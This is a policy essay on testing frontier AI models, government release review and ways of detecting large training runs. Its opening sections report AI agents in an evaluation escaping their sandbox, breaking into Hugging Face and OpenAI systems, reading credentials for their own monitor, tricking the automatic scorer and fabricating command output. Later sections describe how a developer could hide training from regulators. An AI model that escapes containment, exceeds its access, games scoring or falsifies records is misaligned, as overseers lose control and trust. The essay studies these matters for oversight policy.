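In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model kept for internal use. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show the models' true capabilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

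METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarised the findings under the same title. On 8 July an agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and started a message board on a shared internal server. Within four hours, agents on the board had a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They kept going because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

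Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that was supposed to monitor them.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board to move around the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Any argument that the test was safe depended on the sandbox, so the observation in May should have been enough to suspend it. Constantin quotes the company's more cautious conclusion that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

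The incident also undermines the test's results, because a high score no longer measures how well agents exploit the intended flaws once they can produce any answer by cheating. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts METR studied contained false command output that agents had deliberately created. The examples METR saw were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to get better scores, but a model that can work out how a scorer behaves and tamper with the evidence could use the same skills to hide its abilities by scoring badly on purpose.

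The tasks themselves may have contributed to the agents' behavior. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong cited METR's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs couldn't be exploited in the intended way. One reader argued that OpenAI and others should stop using ExploitGym, because an agent given an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

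A law that requires more testing without addressing containment could therefore cause harm. Testers need to switch off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but they can leave on the outside systems that monitor its actions. OpenAI concludes in its report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. Keeping such monitoring on during dangerous tests, and letting it end them automatically, would probably reduce the tests' accuracy very little.

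Most release rules also did not cover the research model. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A test required before release would never have applied to the research model.

### Who should run the tests

The table compares three kinds of tester. Its ratings are judgements, and an auditor's position in particular depends on its contract and the law.

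| Tester | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Full | Knows the model best; may lack weapons knowledge | Low | Fast; can test throughout training |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer or the law grants | High in a few specialist groups | Medium to high | Depends on access |
| Government evaluator | Potentially full, if the law provides for it | Has classified knowledge of threats; often short of AI staff | High from the developer, lower from politicians | Depends on staffing |

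METR's investigation shows how much access matters. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR took no payment and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of safeguards and the company's plans for fixing the problems.

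The investigators also couldn't run the internal model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the activity. To read some 1,300 transcripts in the time they had, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. In one case an AI analyst didn't say plainly that an agent had been malicious and deceptive, though METR found no specific evidence that the analyst had done this intentionally. OpenAI paid for the computation used in the analysis, worth about $400,000, according to LessWrong readers who cited METR's full report.

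Some of those readers went too far in saying that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled the access and could refuse it next time. The report contains a lot of damaging detail that OpenAI might have left out of its own account. But the readers are right that refusing payment doesn't make an auditor independent if the developer chooses the questions. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also treats the limits of the investigation as more worrying than the details it uncovered. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings.

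Governments can get access by law, but they also need people who can use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are two of the American agencies responsible for testing. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA avoided deep cuts but lost leaders in what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge.

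A sensible division of work would have the developer run the full set of tests, an auditor repeat a sample it chooses, and the government handle the parts that need classified knowledge. Each could then catch some of the others' mistakes. This costs more than a single test, so it makes sense only for the most capable models.

### Notice, a power to halt, and approval

After testing, the law can give a government one of three degrees of control. Under a notification rule, the developer reports the results and goes ahead. With a power to halt, the developer can also go ahead, but officials can stop it if they find a reason in time. Under an approval rule, the developer has to wait until officials approve. Belfield's release gate is an approval rule, as the MONITOR Act's would be.

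The last two differ mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. A slow or understaffed agency lets dangerous models through if developers can proceed unless it stops them, and holds up harmless ones if developers must wait for its approval. Approval also gives officials more opportunities to favour one company over another.

Which is better depends partly on whether anyone can undo the release. If customers use a model on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, so a power to halt may be enough. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep their copies whatever the government orders, so approval is the only one of the three that reliably prevents an irreversible release. A halt still disrupts customers. De Mooy points out that organisations relying on Anthropic's models discovered without warning that a government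 decision could cut off an essential supplier.

De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit for any review, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Reviewers would have to choose from a short list of outcomes and give written reasons. The time limit would prevent indefinite delay, but a developer could cooperate slowly and wait for it to run out. Starting the time limit only once the developer has handed over everything the testers need would reduce that problem.

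### The American review of 2026

In 2026, without a new law from Congress, the US government went from inviting companies to share their models to deciding when two companies could release theirs. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with such models before other partners received them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump rejected the draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation, and on 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

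The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it early. The 30-day period comes before those partners get the model, so the wait before public release can be longer than 30 days.

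The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The review period also applies only when a release is planned, so it didn't cover OpenAI's internal research model, whose agents broke into Hugging Face five weeks after the signing.

A classified benchmark is harder to plan for than a compute threshold because developers can't work out for themselves whether a future model will exceed the limit. De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls, which publish limits on features such as encryption strength but keep the government's assessment methods secret. Developers could use a public compute or capability screen to know when to expect a review, and classified tests could then determine how dangerous the model was. Compute would again serve as a first filter, the role Heim and Koessler gave it.

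On 12 June, without waiting for the benchmark, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It described the weakness behind the order as narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

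OpenAI followed on 26 June, launching GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a news report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. An agent started the message board at OpenAI the same day. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity that followed, and it was running without some of its safeguards. The coincidence therefore doesn't prove that the review failed, but it does show how little a release decision covers.

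The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August. An official confirmed this to CBS News on 3 August but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House doesn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review, and the text disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The voluntary process therefore leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse, though the government could still use other powers, such as trade restrictions. The framework also gives the United States no control over Chinese developers, whose best models are often open.

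On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking, outside evaluation, and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

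The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX in place of xAI and gives the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dates depends on a model's release, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a new model before an auditor had examined it.

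### Licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the administration decides which models need review, who gets early access and when the public can have them. After the order against Anthropic, every other developer had a reason to accept a "voluntary" request. In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

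Part of the government's answer is in the June order, which disclaims any authority to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September the vice president again stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

The disclaimer states only that the order's section on model testing doesn't authorise licensing. It doesn't prohibit licensing, although Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as a prohibition. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The export directive therefore didn't violate the order's wording, but it went against what most readers would have expected.

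The launch of GPT-5.6 fits the description of licensing well, since OpenAI changed its plans because the government asked and expanded access after officials agreed. The August framework fits less clearly because outsiders can't read its terms. The Anthropic case is harder to interpret because the company was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk. A judge found that designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies deny that the dispute led to the export directive.

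Many critics accept that the government sometimes needs to stop a model. The Center for American Progress says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). These critics object mainly to secret criteria and the lack of an appeal. About 100 organisations have early access to the reviewed models, but the government hasn't published how it chose those organisations. It also reportedly told its own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments.

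### Legal authority and free speech

A president can't create a mandatory licence by executive order alone because, as De Mooy explains, an order can use only powers that the law already provides. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and De Mooy mentions the same Act as a possible way to make them hand over models. Using it to forbid a release would go much further than using it to collect information.

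The directive to Anthropic relied on export controls instead. Under American rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the country, so an export order can affect a company's customers in California. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so it is debatable whether giving them access counts as exporting the technology. The government hadn't published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, which made its legal basis difficult to assess. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies in court, which leaves companies with fewer grounds for a lawsuit.

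A new law could provide clearer authority, but developers could still argue that it violated their freedom of speech. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected expression and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

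Model weights seem closer to the DVD program. Researchers study them, but people can't read billions of numbers the way they read source code. A test of hacking skill doesn't depend on the opinions a model expresses. The free-speech objection would be much stronger if officials used the review to influence a model's answers, which the Center for American Progress worries they could do in secret.

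In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a government reviewing films before release must act within a short, fixed time, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a court. If judges applied the same standard to AI models, a time limit and written reasons like those De Mooy proposes would also help a law survive. Her proposed appeal to another government authority probably wouldn't be enough without access to a court.

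The voluntary framework is harder to challenge, because a developer that agrees to wait has no formal order to bring before a judge. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech the government dislikes. A developer that relied on that ruling would have to prove that the request was really a threat meant to suppress speech. It would also have to sue the government whose cooperation it needed for its next release.

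## Finding large training runs without changing the chips

A regulator can review a model only if it knows the model exists. To find undeclared training runs, governments can use developers' reports, cloud companies' records, lists of chip owners, inspections and satellite images, none of which needs a new kind of chip. How well these methods work depends largely on how many chips the run uses, because a small cluster leaves fewer records and is easier to hide.

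### How many chips a run needs

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the number of chips:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days at 40 per cent of that rate. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days therefore takes about 32,000 such chips, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200. The table shows how the number falls if the run lasts longer or the chips are faster.

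| Chip speed and length of run | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 180 days | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, one year | 790 | 7,900 |
| 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 90 days | 640 | 6,400 |
| 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, one year | 160 | 1,600 |

A company racing its competitors wouldn't want to spend a year on one run, since better methods would appear before the run finished, but a developer that mainly wanted to avoid attention might accept the delay. Faster chips also tend to use more electricity each, so a site's power use falls less steeply than its chip count. Even so, a regulator that plans for 90-day runs on today's chips will set the minimum site size for its search too high.

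Lowering the threshold has the same effect. If a government lowered it from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 320 chips instead of 3,200.

### Developers' own reports

The easiest source of information is the developer. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024) to follow a mandatory survey it had sent to AI companies that January. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. They would also have reported any cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and internal links faster than 300 gigabits per second. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-teaming results. After its last reportable activity, a company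 would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying, a small burden for firms of this size.

The cluster reports would have been a weak check on the model reports. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s just reaches the reporting threshold, but a developer could complete a reportable run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with only a third as many chips. That cluster would be too small to report, so the government would depend entirely on the developer to declare the run. The proposal also covered only Americans, American organisations and people in the United States, so a foreign company training abroad had no duty to file.

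Penalties give developers a reason to be honest, but only in proportion to the chance of being caught. Hiding a run pays when

chance of detection × penalty < benefit of hiding it

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a $1 million fine costs a developer $500,000 on average, far less than the roughly $31 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP now costs. A $1.5 billion European fine, the maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue, costs $75 million on average even if the chance of detection is only 5 per cent. State regulators with small fines therefore need much better detection than the European Commission, and they have fewer ways to get it.

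Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection at very little cost. An employee may know about an unreleased teacher model, discarded samples or a run booked under another project's name, which an outsider could not infer from chip purchases. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that Commerce add a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to report. Whistleblowing works better for large projects, because fewer people know about small ones and each of them is easier to identify. An employee may also know that a run is large without knowing whether it exceeds the compute threshold.

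Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule two months later.

### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

Many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns those chips has its own records of what the customer used. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, builds on this by proposing that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers declare, and cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use other businesses this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and banks keep records and report suspicious payments.

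The proposal also covers companies that run their own data centres, since otherwise the largest developers would be exempt. These companies would have to treat their internal use as if it were a customer's. But having a company check its own use adds little to self-reporting, so the proposal works best when the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses.

Such a scheme uses identity checks and usage records. Identity checks establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it says it will use the chips for. Usage records show the type and number of chips, the hours, the network layout and the power draw. A cloud company can add up a customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approaches the threshold, an idea that Ansari credits to Egan and Heim. On the assumptions used above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so a warning at half that threshold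 would come at about 3.5 million.

Chip-hours don't show whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one. Software classifiers can estimate this from patterns in power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari reports that such classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose that 5 of a cloud company's 1,000 largest customers are secretly training models while claiming only to run them, and that the classifier is correct 95 per cent of the time for both groups. It would flag nearly all five, along with about 50 innocent customers. A flag would therefore be enough reason to question a customer, but not to cut off their service. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when a customer tries to fool them.

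Heim and his co-authors say that a cloud company can't currently verify what type of data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. They also warn that developers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless several governments adopt the scheme together.

### What the US government has tried with cloud companies

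The Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024, eight months before it proposed one for developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could allow it to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

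An earlier consultation had shown that cloud companies had no common standard for customer information and usually asked only for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters thought that skilled attackers would get past any identity check, and others expected foreign customers to leave for foreign cloud companies if the government could restrict their accounts. The objection about identity checks is stronger for small cyberattacks than for large training runs. A hacker can rent one server under a false name, but a customer who needs thousands of chips for months has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill.

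The rule's more serious limit was that it applied only to foreign customers. An American start-up could have rented enough chips to cross the threshold without its cloud company reporting it. For this reason, Heim and his co-authors wanted the government to extend the records to domestic customers.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* described the rule in March 2025 as proposed but not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have finished it since. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule's reports on training runs, but the identity checks came from a January 2021 order that rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The president has extended that emergency to April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). A government could therefore probably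 revive the identity checks without a new law.

Export controls have since taken over part of the job. Since 2009 the Bureau had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

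The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits it uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s. In 90 days they could perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, so the rule covers much smaller training runs than testing laws do. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

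To comply, data centre operators will have to find out who owns their large customers, which was much of the aim of the 2024 proposal. But the rule depends on the customer's nationality and the chips available to it, regardless of how it uses them. It gives the government no information about an American or European developer that fails to declare a training run.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors say companies need legal clarity before they report on their own customers. The bill would help companies that already want to cooperate, but it would not require others to look for misuse or report it.

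### Registers of chip owners

Cloud records don't cover developers that buy their own chips. A register of advanced chips would cover them by listing each chip's owner and location and recording every resale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global register combined with identity checks on buyers. Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to make a register practical. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor.

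Even without a register, public information can show who owns most leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one organisation could gather a million H100s, it could still carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 90 days. Many different owners probably hold these chips, so the figure is an upper limit on what a hidden project could have.

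The chips' locations are harder to establish than their owners. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it did not look for smaller facilities.

A register shows the most compute that each owner's chips could supply. A company with 500 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s can perform at most 6.3 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 per cent of peak, so a regulator looking for runs above 10^25 FLOP completed within a year can ignore it unless it also rents chips. For companies with enough chips to cross the threshold, the register shows only that they could have done so. It also misses smuggled chips, and chips sold before it began unless owners have to declare them. A government choosing which owners to list should base its cut-off on the year-long run in the table, since a cut-off of 3,200 chips would leave out many owners who could reach 10^25 FLOP by training for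 longer.

### Inspections

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, compare their serial numbers with the register, read the operator's job logs and power records, and question staff. Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. Several add challenge inspections, which the inspecting side can demand when it suspects a particular site.

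American law already provides some of this power. The Defense Production Act, the basis for Commerce's 2024 reporting rule, allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony when it needs to enforce the Act. Using the Act for routine visits to data centres would go further than the reporting rule did, and companies might challenge the visits in court.

For the largest runs, inspectors would have a manageable number of sites to check. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a 32,000-chip run needs about 32 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. To find runs of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to include sites of about 3 megawatts. The number of data centres that size or larger is between that estimate and the 10,000 to 30,000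 above 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors visited a random tenth of sites each year, a developer hiding one run would face a 10 per cent chance of a visit, which would deter it only if the penalty were large.

A visit confirms that the chips are where the owner said, but it is much weaker evidence of what the chips computed, because the operator controls the logs and could have changed or deleted them. Signed records from the chips would help.

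### Power use, cooling and construction

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. To find the others, governments can use building permits, company documents, electricity records and satellite images.

Satellites detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s could fit on about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers that is very unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. One of those four had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, about what a 90-day training run at the EU's threshold would need.

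Ten thousand chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days and 3 × 10^25 in 90 days, but they would need about 290 days to reach 10^26. Satellites can therefore find a new site built for a fast run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while a site big enough for the European threshold of 10^25 may look like any other building. These figures come from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if its owner actively conceals it, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

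Electricity records add some evidence, because a data centre draws nearly constant power while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same flat pattern, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for the method.

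All of these signs reveal computing capacity, so they are most useful for finding secret data centres. Under a domestic testing law, the more likely problem is an undeclared run in a known data centre. A company with 500,000 chips, most of them serving customers, could use 32,000 for training without building anything or buying more power. Satellites and registers would show nothing unusual, and only the company's own records or staff could reveal the run.

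### Dividing a run among cloud companies

A customer can stay below each cloud company's warning level by renting from several of them, at once or one after another. If four companies each supplied 800 chips for 90 days, each would see about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold, even though the finished model would cross it.

Lower warning levels make it harder to hide a run by splitting it among companies. If every company reports a customer who reaches a tenth of the threshold, the customer has to divide the run among more than ten companies to avoid all reports, and get compatible chips and a contract from each. But the reports will also include many more ordinary customers.

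Pooling the reports is a more direct remedy. If each cloud company reported the verified identity of each customer's owner, the type of chip and the chip-hours to a government office, the office could add up each owner's use without seeing any code. It would need to match owners across reports, because a customer using several subsidiaries would otherwise look like several small customers. Cloud companies may dislike revealing their customer lists to a shared body, especially one that includes competitors, which is a reason to send the data to a regulator instead.

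The 2024 cloud proposal contained a partial precedent for pooling data. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, taking part in a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing would have counted in favour of exempting a company from the identity-check programme. That consortium was meant to detect cyberattacks, so it would have needed different data to find training runs. Pooling would also cover only one country unless other governments joined, and a customer could still combine rented chips with its own. To catch that, a regulator would need to add the register's figures to the cloud totals.

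### Training across distant sites

A developer can also spread one run over several places, so that no single site looks large enough. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips combine their corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 810 gigabytes. Sending that takes about 22 seconds over a link of 300 gigabits per second, and 1.8 hours over an office connection of 1 gigabit per second.

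Companies with fast private links between their data centres have already solved much of the problem of training one model across several sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra, which Heim and Koessler list as estimated to exceed the EU's compute threshold, across more than one data centre. Such sites are large and well known, so splitting a run among them does little to hide it.

To train a model over ordinary internet connections, developers let each site train its own copy for many steps before combining the results. Combining every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold, but the copies drift apart, which can make training less efficient. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, using chips on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/170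 of the EU's threshold and 1/630 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year. Later internet-based runs may well have narrowed the gap.

If the method worked at full scale, it would help a developer hide from satellites. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP divided equally among ten sites needs about 3,200 chips at each, well below the number that satellites can reliably detect. If the slower communication wasted a fifth of the work, the developer would need 40,000 chips in total instead of 32,000. The extra 8,000 chips would be expensive, but a well-funded developer could afford them.

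A rule can miss large training runs if it defines a cluster too narrowly. Commerce's 2024 proposal counted machines together only if they were joined by links faster than 300 gigabits per second, so sites with slower connections would have been separate clusters, each perhaps too small to report. The November 2026 export rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. That is a better model for a training rule, although Morrison Foerster lists how to add up capacity as a key issue for companies to comment on.

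Spreading a training run across several sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it. A register that adds up chips by owner still shows the full total, and so do pooled cloud reports. More sites also mean more leases, more suppliers and more staff who might talk. Spreading out a run therefore hinders detection from the air much more than detection from business records, provided the records cover every country where the developer can put its chips.

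## Proving what a cluster computed

Registers and billing records can show that a developer had enough chips for a large run. But a regulator has to rely on the developer's logs to learn what the chips computed. Chips could supply better evidence by signing reports about their own work. Inspectors could also attach their own sensors, or repeat parts of the declared training and see whether they get the same model.

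### A secret key inside the chip

A signed report depends on the chip's root of trust, a small protected part that the rest of the chip's security relies on. It holds a secret key that the manufacturer put there and the owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. This check is called secure boot. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has both features, and cloud companies already use them to protect customers who share hardware.

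The secret key has a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. The chip can then prove facts about itself through attestation, which takes four steps.

1. **Challenge.** The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** The chip calculates a hash of its firmware and settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same one. A chip with a meter could add the number of operations since its last report.
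3. **Signature.** The chip combines the random number with the measurements and signs the result with its secret key.
4. **Verification.** The inspector checks the signature, confirms with the manufacturer that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hash with that of the approved firmware. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.

An H100 can already attest to its firmware, but according to Ansari it can't attest to a whole training run because Nvidia's protected mode doesn't cover many chips working together. That claim relies on an older report, and Nvidia had said it would add support in a later generation, so newer chips may do better.

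A signature is also only as trustworthy as the protection of its key. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an earlier system for protected computing, and an owner with unlimited time alone with a chip has many ways to attack it. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so Shavit wants inspectors to examine some chips in person. Inspectors must also trust the company that wrote the firmware. Publishing the design of the root of trust, as Google's OpenTitan project does, lets outsiders look for hidden flaws.

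### Why a count from each chip isn't enough

The most obvious measurement for a chip to report is the number of operations it has performed. Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, but every circuit would be exposed to an owner who opened the chip. The second puts a single separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third adapts the counters that chips already have, which is the cheapest option but also the easiest to cheat.

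Even a perfect meter on every chip would not show what the cluster computed. In a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations. A chip used to answer customers' questions for 90 days might perform just as many. The same 32,000 readings could come from one training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred runs of 10^24, or no training at all.

A meter's total can also differ from the developer's when the developer has reported honestly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The meter would then show a third more operations than the usual formula gives, although the repeated operations add no further training.

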